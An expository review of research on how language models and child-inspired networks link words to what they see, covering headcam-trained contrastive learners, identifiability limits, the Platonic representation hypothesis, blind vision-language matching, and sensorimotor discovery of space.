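In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Pal, Banerjee and Pani (2026) note in *GAVAGAI* that the scene doesn't show whether the word means "rabbit", "white", "running" or "dinner". Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025) point out in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* that a new word could also name a part of the object. Pointing at the rabbit would not help much, because the finger also points at its fur, colour and ears.

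Hearing a word in more scenes can narrow down what it refers to. Suppose someone says "ball" in n scenes that all contain a ball, and that each of 100 other things is in view half the time, independently. On average, 100 × (½)ⁿ of those other things will have been present every time, which is 50 after one scene, about 3 after five and 0.1 after ten. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. Pal and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Yu and Smith in which adults saw several unfamiliar objects while hearing several invented words, with nothing to show which word went with which object. When they had seen two objects and heard two words at once, they later chose the right object 89% of the time. With three of each they scored 78%, and with four of each 56%.

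The examples have to vary. If every ball in the house is red, ten more scenes with those balls won't show whether "ball" means the object or its color. The floor is also in view nearly every time anyone says "ball". Contrastive training deals with this by using mismatched pairs of frames and utterances. Because the floor also appears in the frames that go with other utterances, it doesn't help to tell the correct frame from the rest.

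Some alternative meanings remain possible however many examples a learner sees. A rabbit is never in view without a set of connected rabbit parts, so no collection of pictures can show whether "gavagai" means the rabbit or the parts. Quine used cases like this to argue that even all the evidence doesn't determine what a word refers to. But the difference doesn't matter for choosing the right picture.

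Children also seem to favour some meanings from the start. A toddler who is shown a ball and an unfamiliar object and asked to "find the dax" tends to choose the unfamiliar one, as if each thing had only one name. This tendency is called mutual exclusivity. Children also extend a new name to objects of the same shape more than to objects of the same colour or texture.

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed people and models one object with an invented name, then an altered version, and asked whether the name still applied. Both people and models accepted changes of texture more readily than changes of shape, but the models often accepted objects that people rejected. In another test, the models were reluctant to use an invented name for something familiar, such as a chair. The five models, which included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were small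 or from earlier generations, so current models may behave differently.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's recordings

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, asked whether contrastive training could learn the meanings of words from what a child sees and hears. They used 61 hours of SAYCam recordings of child S, made when the child was between 6 and 25 months old. The recordings cover roughly 1% of the child's waking life in that period and contain about 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances. The image encoder had already learned from the child's video without labels.

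In the main test, the network received a word and four frames from the child's recordings, and chose the frame most similar to the word. The test covered 22 categories, such as "ball", "crib" and "stairs".

| System | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Same network, trained with utterances assigned to the wrong frames | 26.7% |
| Same network, with a random image encoder that training left unchanged | 38.0% |
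| Network trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% |
| CLIP | 66.7% |
| Linear probe trained on thousands of labelled frames | 81.6% |

The network had the same frames and utterances in both cases, so the second row shows that it learned from the timing of speech and sight. CLIP's small lead makes the child-trained network look better than it is, because CLIP had never trained on this child's home. The linear probe's score also shows that the frames contain more information about the categories than either system used.

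Labels also help much more per example. A probe trained on 1% of the labelled frames scored 65.9%, and Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled frame is worth at least seven examples from ordinary speech.

The network connected things that shared a name even when they looked different, which image features alone might not have done. The word "stairs" was close to two separate clusters of frames, one of wooden stairs indoors and one of a blue set outdoors. "Puzzle" likewise covered alphabet puzzles and animal puzzles.

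A second test used photographs of single objects on a white background, from 64 categories whose names occurred in the recordings. Accuracy fell to 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. The network did better than chance on 58 of the categories but got more than half the trials right on only 16. Some of the words were rare, with just three examples of "pizza" and "kayak", which added to the difficulty of the unfamiliar pictures.

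The network had help that a child lacks. People had transcribed the speech, so the network received separate written words instead of sound, and it went through the same recordings many times in shuffled order. When Jiang and colleagues tested how much the repetition matters, their version of the network scored 57.3% after 400 shuffled passes but only 27.5% after one pass in the original order. BabyCL, their system with a memory for earlier events, reached 43.4%.

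### More children and more hours

Vong and Lake used speech-recognition software to transcribe all of SAYCam, which gave them about seven times as many utterances from three children. For child S alone, the data grew about 3.5-fold, but accuracy on the original 22 categories rose only from 61.6% to 63.2%. The new videos mostly showed the same home and objects. A network trained only on videos that supplied none of the test frames still scored 57.1%, so the earlier result did not depend on memorising particular scenes.

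They then trained a separate network for each child and tested it on 41 categories from that child's own recordings. The best scores were 51% for child S, 49% for child Y and 43% for child A, where guessing would again score 25%. After watching some of child A's videos, Vong and Lake suggested that this child's score was lower because the parents were often talking to each other about something out of view.

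Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *EgoBabyVLM*, training two kinds of network on 863 hours of BabyView video. One was contrastive, and the other learned to produce the utterance that went with a frame. Each test question offers two choices, so guessing scores 50%. The questions cover nouns, adjectives and grammar, using realistic and cartoon pictures that differ from the children's video. The contrastive network averaged 53.6% and the other 50.5%. When trained instead on a similar number of captioned images, they scored 66.5% and 61.9%.

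These scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the number of choices differs. As a rough correction, suppose a network has learned a share k of the words and guesses the rest. With m choices it will score

k + (1 − k)/m

Vong and colleagues' score of 61.6% then corresponds to a k of 49%, and their 34.7% on isolated objects corresponds to 13%. Lin and colleagues' contrastive network scored 53.4% on nouns and adjectives, a k of 7%. The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, since both found that little of the learning carried over to pictures unlike the training video.

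There is now fairly strong evidence that a simple network can link a few dozen common nouns with familiar sights in a child's own home. The result held for three children and several text encoder designs. There is much less evidence that such a network can apply the words it learns to pictures from elsewhere, or that more hours of the same kind of recording would be enough for it to do so.

### Speech about things out of view

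One reason for the difficulty is that adults often talk about things the child can't see. Tan and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each utterance in 325 hours of speech from BabyView matched the video frames recorded at the same time. They had first checked that people also found high-scoring pairs easier to match. Only 12.64% of adult utterances matched closely, and the figure ranged from about 8% to 16% across families. The method may miss some matches because it ignores the edges of the frame and anything that comes into view a few seconds later.

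Lin and colleagues tested the effect of mismatches by giving images the wrong captions. The contrastive network's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.6% with half the captions reassigned, to 61.2% with three quarters, and to 48.8% with all. Matching pairs are necessary, but accuracy stayed surprisingly high when most were wrong. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but mismatches in a home follow routines, so the same wrong object may be in view every time an adult says a certain word.

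Two recent systems try to find the part of the scene that a word refers to. Pal and colleagues estimate that 74% of the content words in their recordings of child S name nothing in view. They started with a network that learned to produce the utterance for each frame. It chose the right picture out of four 32.4% of the time. Making it assign every word to some region of the frame lowered accuracy to 28.1%. In their simulations, forced matching linked words to things nearly always in view, such as hands and the floor. Allowing a word to match nothing raised accuracy on the real recordings to 41.5%. Limiting how many words one region could take, a form of mutual exclusivity, raised it to 48.7%. Their image encoder came from DINOv2, so it had already learned from a large collection of images from outside the home.

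In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) added a way of picking out objects to Vong and colleagues' method. Their system, BabyMind, outlines possible objects in several frames around an utterance, links the outlines that seem to show the same thing, and matches the words to the best candidate. On 15 categories, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.8%, or 39 more correct answers in 1,500 trials. Accuracy improved for "basket", "foot" and "hand" but fell from 86% to 75% for "ball". Silva and colleagues report only one training run of each system, so the overall gain could be partly due to chance. The outlines also came from a ready-made segmentation tool, so the experiment tests whether knowing about objects helps with learning words, but doesn't test how a learner would acquire that knowledge.

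### Links to the context instead of the object

A network can choose the right picture for a word without having linked the word to the object. If it represents "crib" as similar to pictures of the bedroom, it will often pick the frame with the crib because the other three frames show other places. Certain errors reveal that the network has linked the word to the place.

Tan and colleagues found that CLIP gave a fairly high score to "Should I get you a fork?" when it was paired with a kitchen scene that contained no fork. Vong and colleagues' network placed the word "hand" close to pictures of sand, because adults in the recordings mostly talked about hands when the child was playing in sand. The network had correctly learned when people said the word but had linked it to the wrong part of the scene, and more visits to the sandpit would have strengthened the error.

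Vong and colleagues mapped which parts of a frame most affected the match. In their examples, the important regions for "ball" and "car" followed the object across different views, but those for "cat" and "paper" sometimes lay elsewhere. Pal and colleagues measured how well their system located objects by comparing the region it selected with a box people had drawn around the object. The overlap, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.18 to 0.38 with their two additions, so even the improved system often located the object poorly.

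A more direct test is to remove the object and leave everything else in place. If the match with "fork" stays as strong, the word is linked to the kitchen. Putting the fork on a beach tests whether the match holds without the kitchen. The photographs on white backgrounds also removed all context, but they introduced unfamiliar objects too, so the drop to 34.7% doesn't show how much of the earlier success came from context.

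### How a network uses the scene to predict a word

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026; first version October 2025) looked inside small networks to find out how such a link works in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*. They began with transcripts of conversations with children, which included notes on what was happening. They gave every word two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The "book" in the note "takes book from mother" and the "book" in the speech "a book in it" were as different to the network as "book" and "horse", so it had to learn any connection between them.

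The networks started from random parameters and learned only to predict the next token. To test them, Wu and colleagues used a scene such as "asked for a new book", followed by the spoken words "I love this". They compared the probability of the spoken "book" with its probability when the scene mentioned a toy instead:

G = log [Pr(spoken "book" | book in scene) / Pr(spoken "book" | toy in scene)]

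If the scene raises the probability from 2% to 8%, G is log 4, or about 1.39. Wu and colleagues averaged G over 100 nouns, testing each in ten sentence patterns and using the other 99 as mismatches. In transformers, the standard design for language models, the average kept growing during training. At first, the words with the largest gains were those whose two forms had often occurred close together in the training text. Later, how often the two forms occurred together explained less of the difference between words, although the average gain was still rising.

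Transformers contain attention heads, small components that copy information from one position in the text to another. In a 12-layer network, Wu and colleagues found heads that carried information from the scene's "book" to the position just before the spoken word. They call these aggregate heads, and most were in the seventh and eighth layers. Late in training, about seven were active in a typical example. Switching them off raised the average penalty on the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves its probability. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left the penalty at 4.76. The network therefore used the aggregate heads to make its predictions, which a linear probe could not have shown.

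In this first experiment, people had already described the scene in words, so the network linked one set of symbols with another. Wu and colleagues repeated it with photographs and conversations about them, using DINOv2 to turn each photograph into vectors. For the mismatched case, an image generator painted over the object and left the rest of the photograph unchanged, a test that can separate the object from its context. The correct word was still more probable when the object was there, though the effect was smaller. Switching off the heads that drew on the object's part of the picture raised the penalty from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

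The effect also appeared in Mamba-2, a newer design, but hardly appeared in LSTMs, an older one. Both process text in order and keep a running summary of it. LSTMs learned which tokens occurred together but made little use of this when predicting the spoken word. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the way LSTMs compress earlier text, which makes it hard to retrieve one particular item. Mamba-2 compresses earlier text too, so the explanation must depend on how a network stores and retrieves items in its summary.

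## What structure alone leaves undetermined

Every network that learned words from a child's recordings was trained on utterances paired with views of the scene. Suppose we remove the pairing, leaving a large collection of pictures and a large collection of sentences, with no record of which belong together. A learner can still work out how the pictures relate to one another, and how the sentences do. Some researchers think these two patterns of relations are often enough to connect the collections. But patterns of relations provably leave some choices open, however much data a learner has.

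### Causes that can be rotated

A hypothetical program draws discs. For each picture, it picks two random numbers, z₁ for the disc's size and z₂ for its brightness. Both are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner receives only the pictures and tries to recover z₁ and z₂.

Now take two other numbers:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

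This rotates the plane of z₁ and z₂ by 45 degrees. A disc with z₁ = z₂ = 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0. Raising u makes a disc larger and brighter, and raising v makes it smaller and brighter. The probability density of the original numbers is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

The joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change, so u and v are independent standard Gaussians too. A program that picked u and v at random and converted them into size and brightness would draw the same pictures just as often. This is true for any angle of rotation. Similarly, the Columbia pendulum program could describe its data with more than one set of variables, and it found different ones each time the researchers restarted it.

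Hidden causes are identifiable if the data determine them uniquely, up to ambiguities that one can state in advance, such as their order. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence alone never guarantees this when there are two or more causes. Let the causes have any density of the form

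p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(zₙ), with n > 1

Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j). A learner that separates the components of z therefore mixes the components of f(z), and the data can't show which set is the real one.

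The theorem also holds for causes that aren't Gaussian. If two independent causes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair, and convert back. The pair (0.84, 0.84) becomes (1, 1), then (1.41, 0), and finally (0.92, 0.50). The new values are also independent and evenly spread.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven collections of pictures with known causes, using six methods designed to separate those causes. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not tell which networks had succeeded without labels.

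### Conditions that remove the ambiguity

The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and real data may come from a narrower class. One case has been familiar since the 1990s. If the causes are not Gaussian and the data are a linear mixture of them, a method called independent component analysis can recover them up to order, sign and scale. Two evenly spread causes fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value on one axis forces the other value close to the middle. The rotated numbers are no longer independent, so they give themselves away. (The percentile trick gets round this only by being nonlinear.)

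Changes over time can reveal the causes even when they are Gaussian. Suppose the discs form a video in which size changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive frames, while brightness changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. Within one frame, u and v are still uncorrelated, but the correlation between u in one frame and v in the next is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4. Size and brightness are uncorrelated at every delay, so a learner that looks for causes with this property will find them. If both changed at the same rate, the correlation between u and v would be zero across frames too, and the rotation would again be undetectable.

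An auxiliary variable is something else the learner observes that affects the causes, such as which of two machines drew the picture. If size has a variance of 4 and brightness has a variance of 1 in the second machine's pictures, then u and v have a covariance of −1.5 in those pictures, so they can't be independent causes. An intervention is even better. If someone holds the size fixed and changes only the brightness, u and v rise and fall together.

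These small calculations assume the learner has already recovered the causes up to a rotation. For nonlinear mixtures, which include most real pictures, the known proofs need stronger conditions. Locatello and colleagues note that earlier work got around the problem by using video or partial labels.

More varied data can remove some ambiguities but not others. If a learner has only a few images labelled "kitchen", the label could equally well mean "indoors" or "furniture", but more varied images would settle which. More data cannot separate two concepts if the complete set of data that each could ever produce is the same. Achille and Soatto (2022) call such concepts indistinguishable in *On Binding Objects to Symbols*. The rotated causes are indistinguishable in this sense, and so, as far as pictures go, are Quine's rabbits and sets of connected rabbit parts.

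Even a learner that recovers the two causes of the discs perfectly has two numbers without names. Nothing marks one of them as size.

### Lining up two patterns of distances

Names might come from comparing the pattern with another one. Suppose a vision network has sorted pictures into three groups, and a text network has vectors for three words. These are the distances within each network:

| Groups of pictures | Distance | Words | Distance |
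|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | bowl and tree | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | cup and bowl | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | cup and tree | 7 |

Only one assignment fits all three distances: group 1 is the bowls, group 2 the trees and group 3 the cups. In general, a program looks for the assignment π that minimises

D(π) = Σ (xᵢⱼ − y_π(i)π(j))²

where xᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j, and y is the distance between the words assigned to them. The right assignment scores 0. Swapping "cup" and "bowl" scores 2, and the other four assignments score between 32 and 50. A small error in the distances could therefore swap the cup and the bowl, but only a large one could turn the tree into crockery.

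If the tree is instead equally far from both, at a distance of 6, swapping "cup" and "bowl" no longer changes any distance, so two assignments score 0. Maps of sensors had the same ambiguity with mirror images. One anchor, a known pairing such as a picture labelled "cup", would identify the correct assignment, though a picture labelled "tree" would not. A fourth item could also break the symmetry, for example if both networks place teapots closer to cups than to bowls.

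With ten items there are 3,628,800 assignments, few enough to check one by one. With forty there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷, and how well each pairing fits depends on all the others, so a program can't choose each pairing separately.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

This kind of matching works only if separately trained networks arrive at similar distances. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they increasingly do. It proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the things outside.

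They support this with an argument about an idealised world, in which pictures and sentences both record every event by a one-to-one code that loses nothing. A contrastive network that learns which observations occur close together in time ends up, apart from a constant, with the similarities

K(a, b) = log [Pr(a, b) / (Pr(a) Pr(b))]

If cups and saucers each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 5%, K is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. Encoding the events as pictures or as sentences doesn't change these probabilities, so networks trained on either should learn the same similarities.

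Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions lose a lot of information, and ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their argument also establishes only a shared table of similarities. If that table has a symmetry, like the one between the cup and the bowl above, the symmetry remains even after perfect convergence.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates the hypothesis in terms of one hidden space that generates every kind of data. Methods for aligning representations then assume that learning recovers this space, up to changes such as shifts, scaling and rotations. Put this way, the hypothesis is a claim about identifiability, and it needs the kind of assumptions Locatello and colleagues showed to be unavoidable.

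Huh and colleagues measured convergence using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image and its caption, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the highest overlap was 16%. They left open whether this means poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

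### Matching without any pairs

A score of 0.16 can still be enough to match categories, because averages over many pictures are much more reliable than single pictures. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, averaged a vision network's vectors for all the pictures in each of ten categories, and a language model's vectors for several phrases about each category. They then checked every possible way to pair the picture averages with the phrase averages. With DINOv2 as the vision network, the best pairing was correct for 80% of the categories on CIFAR-10 and all of them on CINIC-10, a similar collection, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

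The pictures were already sorted into categories by label, so only the names were missing. In a harder test, a program grouped the pictures itself and then matched the groups to the names. The best combination of networks classified 51.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Matching larger sets of categories worked only when the researchers chose categories that the two networks were known to represent similarly, which requires knowing the true pairs.

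Translation between two text encoders is an easier problem. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a system called vec2vec on a million vectors from each of two encoders, with the two sets made from different passages. Training rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from real vectors, that return to the original vector when translated back, and that preserve the similarities between passages. For one pair of encoders, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector 99% of the time, compared with 0% without translation.

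Some of the other perfect scores are less impressive, because those encoders' vectors were already so similar that they scored perfectly without translation. Translation also got worse on unfamiliar material, with one pair of encoders falling from 84% on ordinary text to 1% on medical records. Jha and colleagues trained each system from several starting points and kept the best, since this kind of training is unstable.

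Aligning images with text proved much harder than aligning text encoders with each other. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) introduced GeoWarP, which uses two unpaired collections of vectors. It sorts the images into 30 clusters and the texts into another 30, then matches the clusters so that the similarities among the image clusters line up as well as possible with those among the text clusters. Repeating this on fresh samples gives a rough map between the two spaces. The program then alternates between matching individual images to texts using the current map and calculating the rotation that best fits those matches.

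Yin, Mao and colleagues (*From Pairwise to Collective*, 2026) found that such searches often fail and that pooling encoders helps. They ran seven vision encoders on the same images and three text encoders on the same texts. They knew which vectors came from the same image or text, so they could merge the vision encoders into one space and the text encoders into another. Their system, ConsensusAlign, then needs only one blind match between the two spaces. They compared the methods on 21 combinations of encoders, each with five random starts. The images used for fitting came from one half of COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and the captions came from the other half.

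| Method | Error | Failed fits | Pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 of 105 | 3.2% |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 of 105 | 10.9% |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.010 | 0 of 105 | 19.6% |
| Rotation fitted to 41,391 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 of 105 | 24.7% |

The error is the share of wrong captions that rank above the right one, so guessing gives 0.5. A fit failed if its error exceeded 0.05. The last column averages ten classification tests.

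ConsensusAlign comes surprisingly close to the method trained with the pairs. But the researchers tested it on about 40,500 captions, so its error of 0.01 means around 400 wrong captions still rank above the right one. CLIP, which learned from pairs, has an error of 0.0006 in Schnaus and colleagues' tests.

The COCO captions also help. People wrote each one to describe a photograph, so the captions and photographs cover the same kinds of scene in similar proportions. When Schnaus and colleagues took the captions from another collection, GeoWarP's average error rose from 0.154 to 0.236, even though those captions also describe photographs. Most writing doesn't describe photographs, and Schnaus and colleagues expect it to share less structure with images.

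ConsensusAlign did no better than guessing on radiology images and on molecules. A rotation fitted to the true pairs had errors of 0.15 and 0.06, so a usable correspondence between the spaces did exist. But wrong maps got higher matching scores than the right ones, so a more thorough search for the best fit would still return a wrong map.

### Is the agreement real?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined the evidence for convergence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and showed that large networks can look similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. With a fixed number of test items, wider networks score higher on some common similarity measures even when their contents are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 30 layers each, that means 900 comparisons,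 any of which could score high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times and repeating the whole analysis. If s is the real score and τ is a value that shuffled pairs exceed only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities. Before the correction, its correlation with the ability of the language model was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. The neighbour-counting score of Huh and colleagues hardly changed, with a correlation near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

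Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, think that even this is too generous. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so neighbours may share only a broad category, such as both being animals. When they kept the same test items but increased the number of candidates to 15 million, the share of common neighbours between images and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections. For a captioned photograph of a car, the nearest neighbours in a vision network might be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model might be captions about the same make.

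When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. This fits the blind matching results fairly well. An error of 0.01 puts the right caption near the top 1%, and the shared structure seems to narrow the match only about that far.

Longer captions raised the agreement between language models and vision networks, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Stronger language models have also stopped raising it, at least when strength is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Koepke and colleagues compared all these language models with DINOv2 networks, so better vision networks might still raise the agreement.

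A common reality is only one possible explanation for the coarse agreement. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained systems share structure but reject the Platonic reading. The shared structure might come from the learning algorithms, from the way human brains process information or from conditions on Earth, since people produced all the data. For example, a photographer and a caption writer both pay attention to the dog and ignore the gravel, and that alone could lead two networks trained on their work to agree about dogs.

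### What text contains about the senses

A model trained only on text has no pictures to match, but it may still have learned relations that come from perception. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how similar they look to people, by how often they occur together in images, and by a language model's representations of their names. The three arrangements were roughly the same. This followed up work by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that colour distances in language models closely match human perception, more so in larger models.

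Such a model can place orange between red and yellow without ever receiving light. To connect this arrangement to a camera, it would need to match its hues to the camera's, as with the cup and the bowl. Six evenly spaced hues on a circle can be rotated to six positions and flipped in each, so there are twelve equally good matches. Knowing one correct pair would reduce these to two, and a second pair would leave only one, unless its hue was directly opposite the first. Real colours are less symmetrical, since the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so they may need fewer known pairs or none.

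Text also contains much information about shape and space. If enough sentences give the distances between towns, a learner can map the towns much as Pierce and Kuipers' program mapped its sensors. Huh and colleagues report that Sharma and colleagues (2024) had language models write programs that draw pictures, and that the pictures were good enough to train a decent vision network. Drawing programs contain coordinates, so the text these models learned from already included spatial layouts that people had written down.

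Even a few anchors can help a lot. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Aho and colleagues in which a program was given the right pictures for some words and had to match two new words to two new pictures. It chose the match that best preserved the similarities to the words it had been given. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 given words and about 90% with 83, where guessing would score 50%. It did better when it learned the words in the order children learn them than in random order. GeoWarP can also use anchors, and with 20 pairs it matched or beat five of seven other methods that were given 1,000 pairs.

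Anchors can't supply detail that the text never contained. Xie and Alanwar compare language to a shared codebook in which text holds the entries and their relations, while the senses supply the content. They point out that people born blind learn much about what animals look like from language, and that their knowledge matches sighted people's on most features but diverges on colour. This is consistent with the results on colour words, because knowing how orange relates to red is different from knowing which animals are orange, and people may seldom mention an animal's colour when everyone in the conversation can see it.

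### Newman's objection

All these matches are between two measured patterns. An older debate concerns what we can learn about the world from only one pattern. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world outside our experience. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that knowing only its structure would mean knowing almost nothing about it.

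Suppose we know only that the world contains three things and a relation that links the first to the second and the second to the third. Any three things fit this description. Given a spoon, the Moon and a shoe, for example, we can define a relation that holds only between the spoon and the Moon and between the Moon and the shoe. We can do the same for any structure, however complicated, as long as there are enough things to fill its places. Saying that some relation with a given structure exists therefore tells us only how many things there are.

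This problem also applies to the cup, the bowl and the tree. Only one assignment fitted the distances, but only because we had fixed what counts as a distance on both sides. Someone who prefers the swapped assignment can make it fit perfectly by defining a new quantity, "distance*", which is 6 between the cup and the tree and 7 between the bowl and the tree.

Most people will feel that distance* is cheating. In the 1980s the philosopher David Lewis turned this thought into a reply. He argued that some relations, such as being heavier than something, are natural, while others are arbitrary lists, and that a theory is about the natural ones unless something rules them out. If only natural relations count, we can learn a great deal about the world from structure. A critic can still ask what makes a relation natural, and the answer can't come from the structure itself.

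Causal links also narrow the choice. Russell accepted Newman's objection in a letter and added that he had been assuming some links in space and time between our experiences and the things outside them. A camera has such links. Light from a particular cup produced particular numbers, so those numbers can't later be reassigned to a different object. In the failed match on radiology images, the wrong map fitted the patterns better than the right one. It was wrong only because of a causal link, since somebody had written each caption about a particular scan.

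Causal links still don't fully determine what a feature represents. Suppose a network has a feature that responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights. It might represent horses, in which case its response to cows is an error, or it might correctly represent "horse, or cow on a dark night". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures behind the Platonic hypothesis cannot solve it, because they record only what varies together. They would rate two networks that confuse the same cows with horses as perfectly similar. The paper suggests looking instead at the tasks a system uses its representations for.

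## What acting on the world adds

Recorded data often fit more than one account of what causes what. A learner that can change something and observe the result may be able to tell these accounts apart.

### Watching and intervening

Suppose a camera takes one picture a minute of a machine with a lever and a lamp. In 500 pictures the lever is up and the lamp is on, and in another 500 the lever is down and the lamp is off. The lever could be a switch for the lamp. Or a timer could control the lamp, and the lamp's current could power an electromagnet that lifts the lever. Both machines produce the same pictures. A network that learns to predict the lamp from the lever will always be right with either machine.

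Now raise the lever by hand while the lamp is off. If the lever is a switch, the lamp comes on. If the electromagnet normally lifts the lever, the lamp stays off. Researchers who study causation write do(up) for a lever that someone has raised from outside, whatever the lamp was doing:

| | Lever is a switch | Electromagnet lifts lever |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(lamp on, given lever up) | 1 | 1 |
| Pr(lamp on, given do(up) at a random moment) | 1 | 0.5 |

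If the lamp stays off after the push, the timer might be moving the lever directly. Testing that would take a different action, such as unscrewing the bulb to cut the current.

A film of somebody else pushing the lever can be just as informative, but only if the push didn't depend on the lamp. If that person raises the lever whenever the lamp comes on, the film contains the same pattern as the original pictures. A learner can avoid this problem by moving the lever itself at random times.

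### A rat's head with unlabelled wires

A learner can also discover facts about space by comparing the changes it causes with the changes it only observes. Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, trace this idea to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that we learn about space through changes we can cancel by moving. For example, if a red ball moves a metre away from you, the image on your retina changes. If you then walk a metre in the same direction, the old image returns.

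Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues (2003), in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors and effectors*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They simulated a rat's head with two ears, eight whiskers and 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, which together gave 90 signals. The algorithm received these signals randomly mixed into 300 numbers. It sent out 300 numbers of its own, which were randomly mixed into 16 controls. Six of these moved and turned the head, and each eye had three for its direction, one for its pupil and one for its eyelids. The surroundings were nine small lights. The algorithm had no information about the head, its surroundings or how the numbers were mixed.

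It worked in three steps, all starting from the same posture:

1. The lights stayed still while the algorithm varied its outputs slightly and measured how fast the inputs changed. The inputs could change in 14 independent ways. There were 16 controls, but closing the pupil and lowering the eyelids both just reduced the light entering the eye, so each eye had one control fewer than it seemed.
2. The algorithm held its outputs constant while the lights moved. The inputs could now change in 27 independent ways, because each of the nine lights could move in three directions.
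3. The algorithm put the two sets of changes together. If they had nothing in common, there would be 14 + 27 = 41 independent changes, but it found only 35.

The general rule is

dim(A ∩ B) = dim A + dim B − dim(A + B)

where A contains the input changes that the head can produce, B contains those that the lights can produce, and dim counts independent directions. The overlap is therefore 41 − 35 = 6. Moving the head to the left changes the inputs in the same way as moving all the lights to the right, and turning the head has the same effect as turning all the lights around it the other way. A rigid object in three-dimensional space can move in three independent directions and turn about three axes, which makes six.

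The same calculation works in a simpler world, where an eye can slide along a line and adjust its pupil, and two lamps in front of it can also slide along the line. The eye can produce two kinds of change, and so can the pair of lamps. Sliding the eye has the same effect as sliding both lamps the other way, so only three of the four changes are independent. The overlap is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which matches the line's one dimension.

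The answer doesn't depend on how the sensors encode the world. The sensory input is S = φ(M, E), where M is the motor output and E is the state of the environment. Suppose we re-encode every input with a function h that gives different inputs different codes. Two situations will then produce the same h(S) exactly when they produce the same S. So if a head movement cancels the effect of moving the lights in one code, it also does so in every other such code.

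The algorithm also requires a smooth code, because it measures rates of change. Encrypting each input with a fixed key would preserve the exact coincidences, but even a tiny movement would then scramble the whole input, leaving no rate of change to measure.

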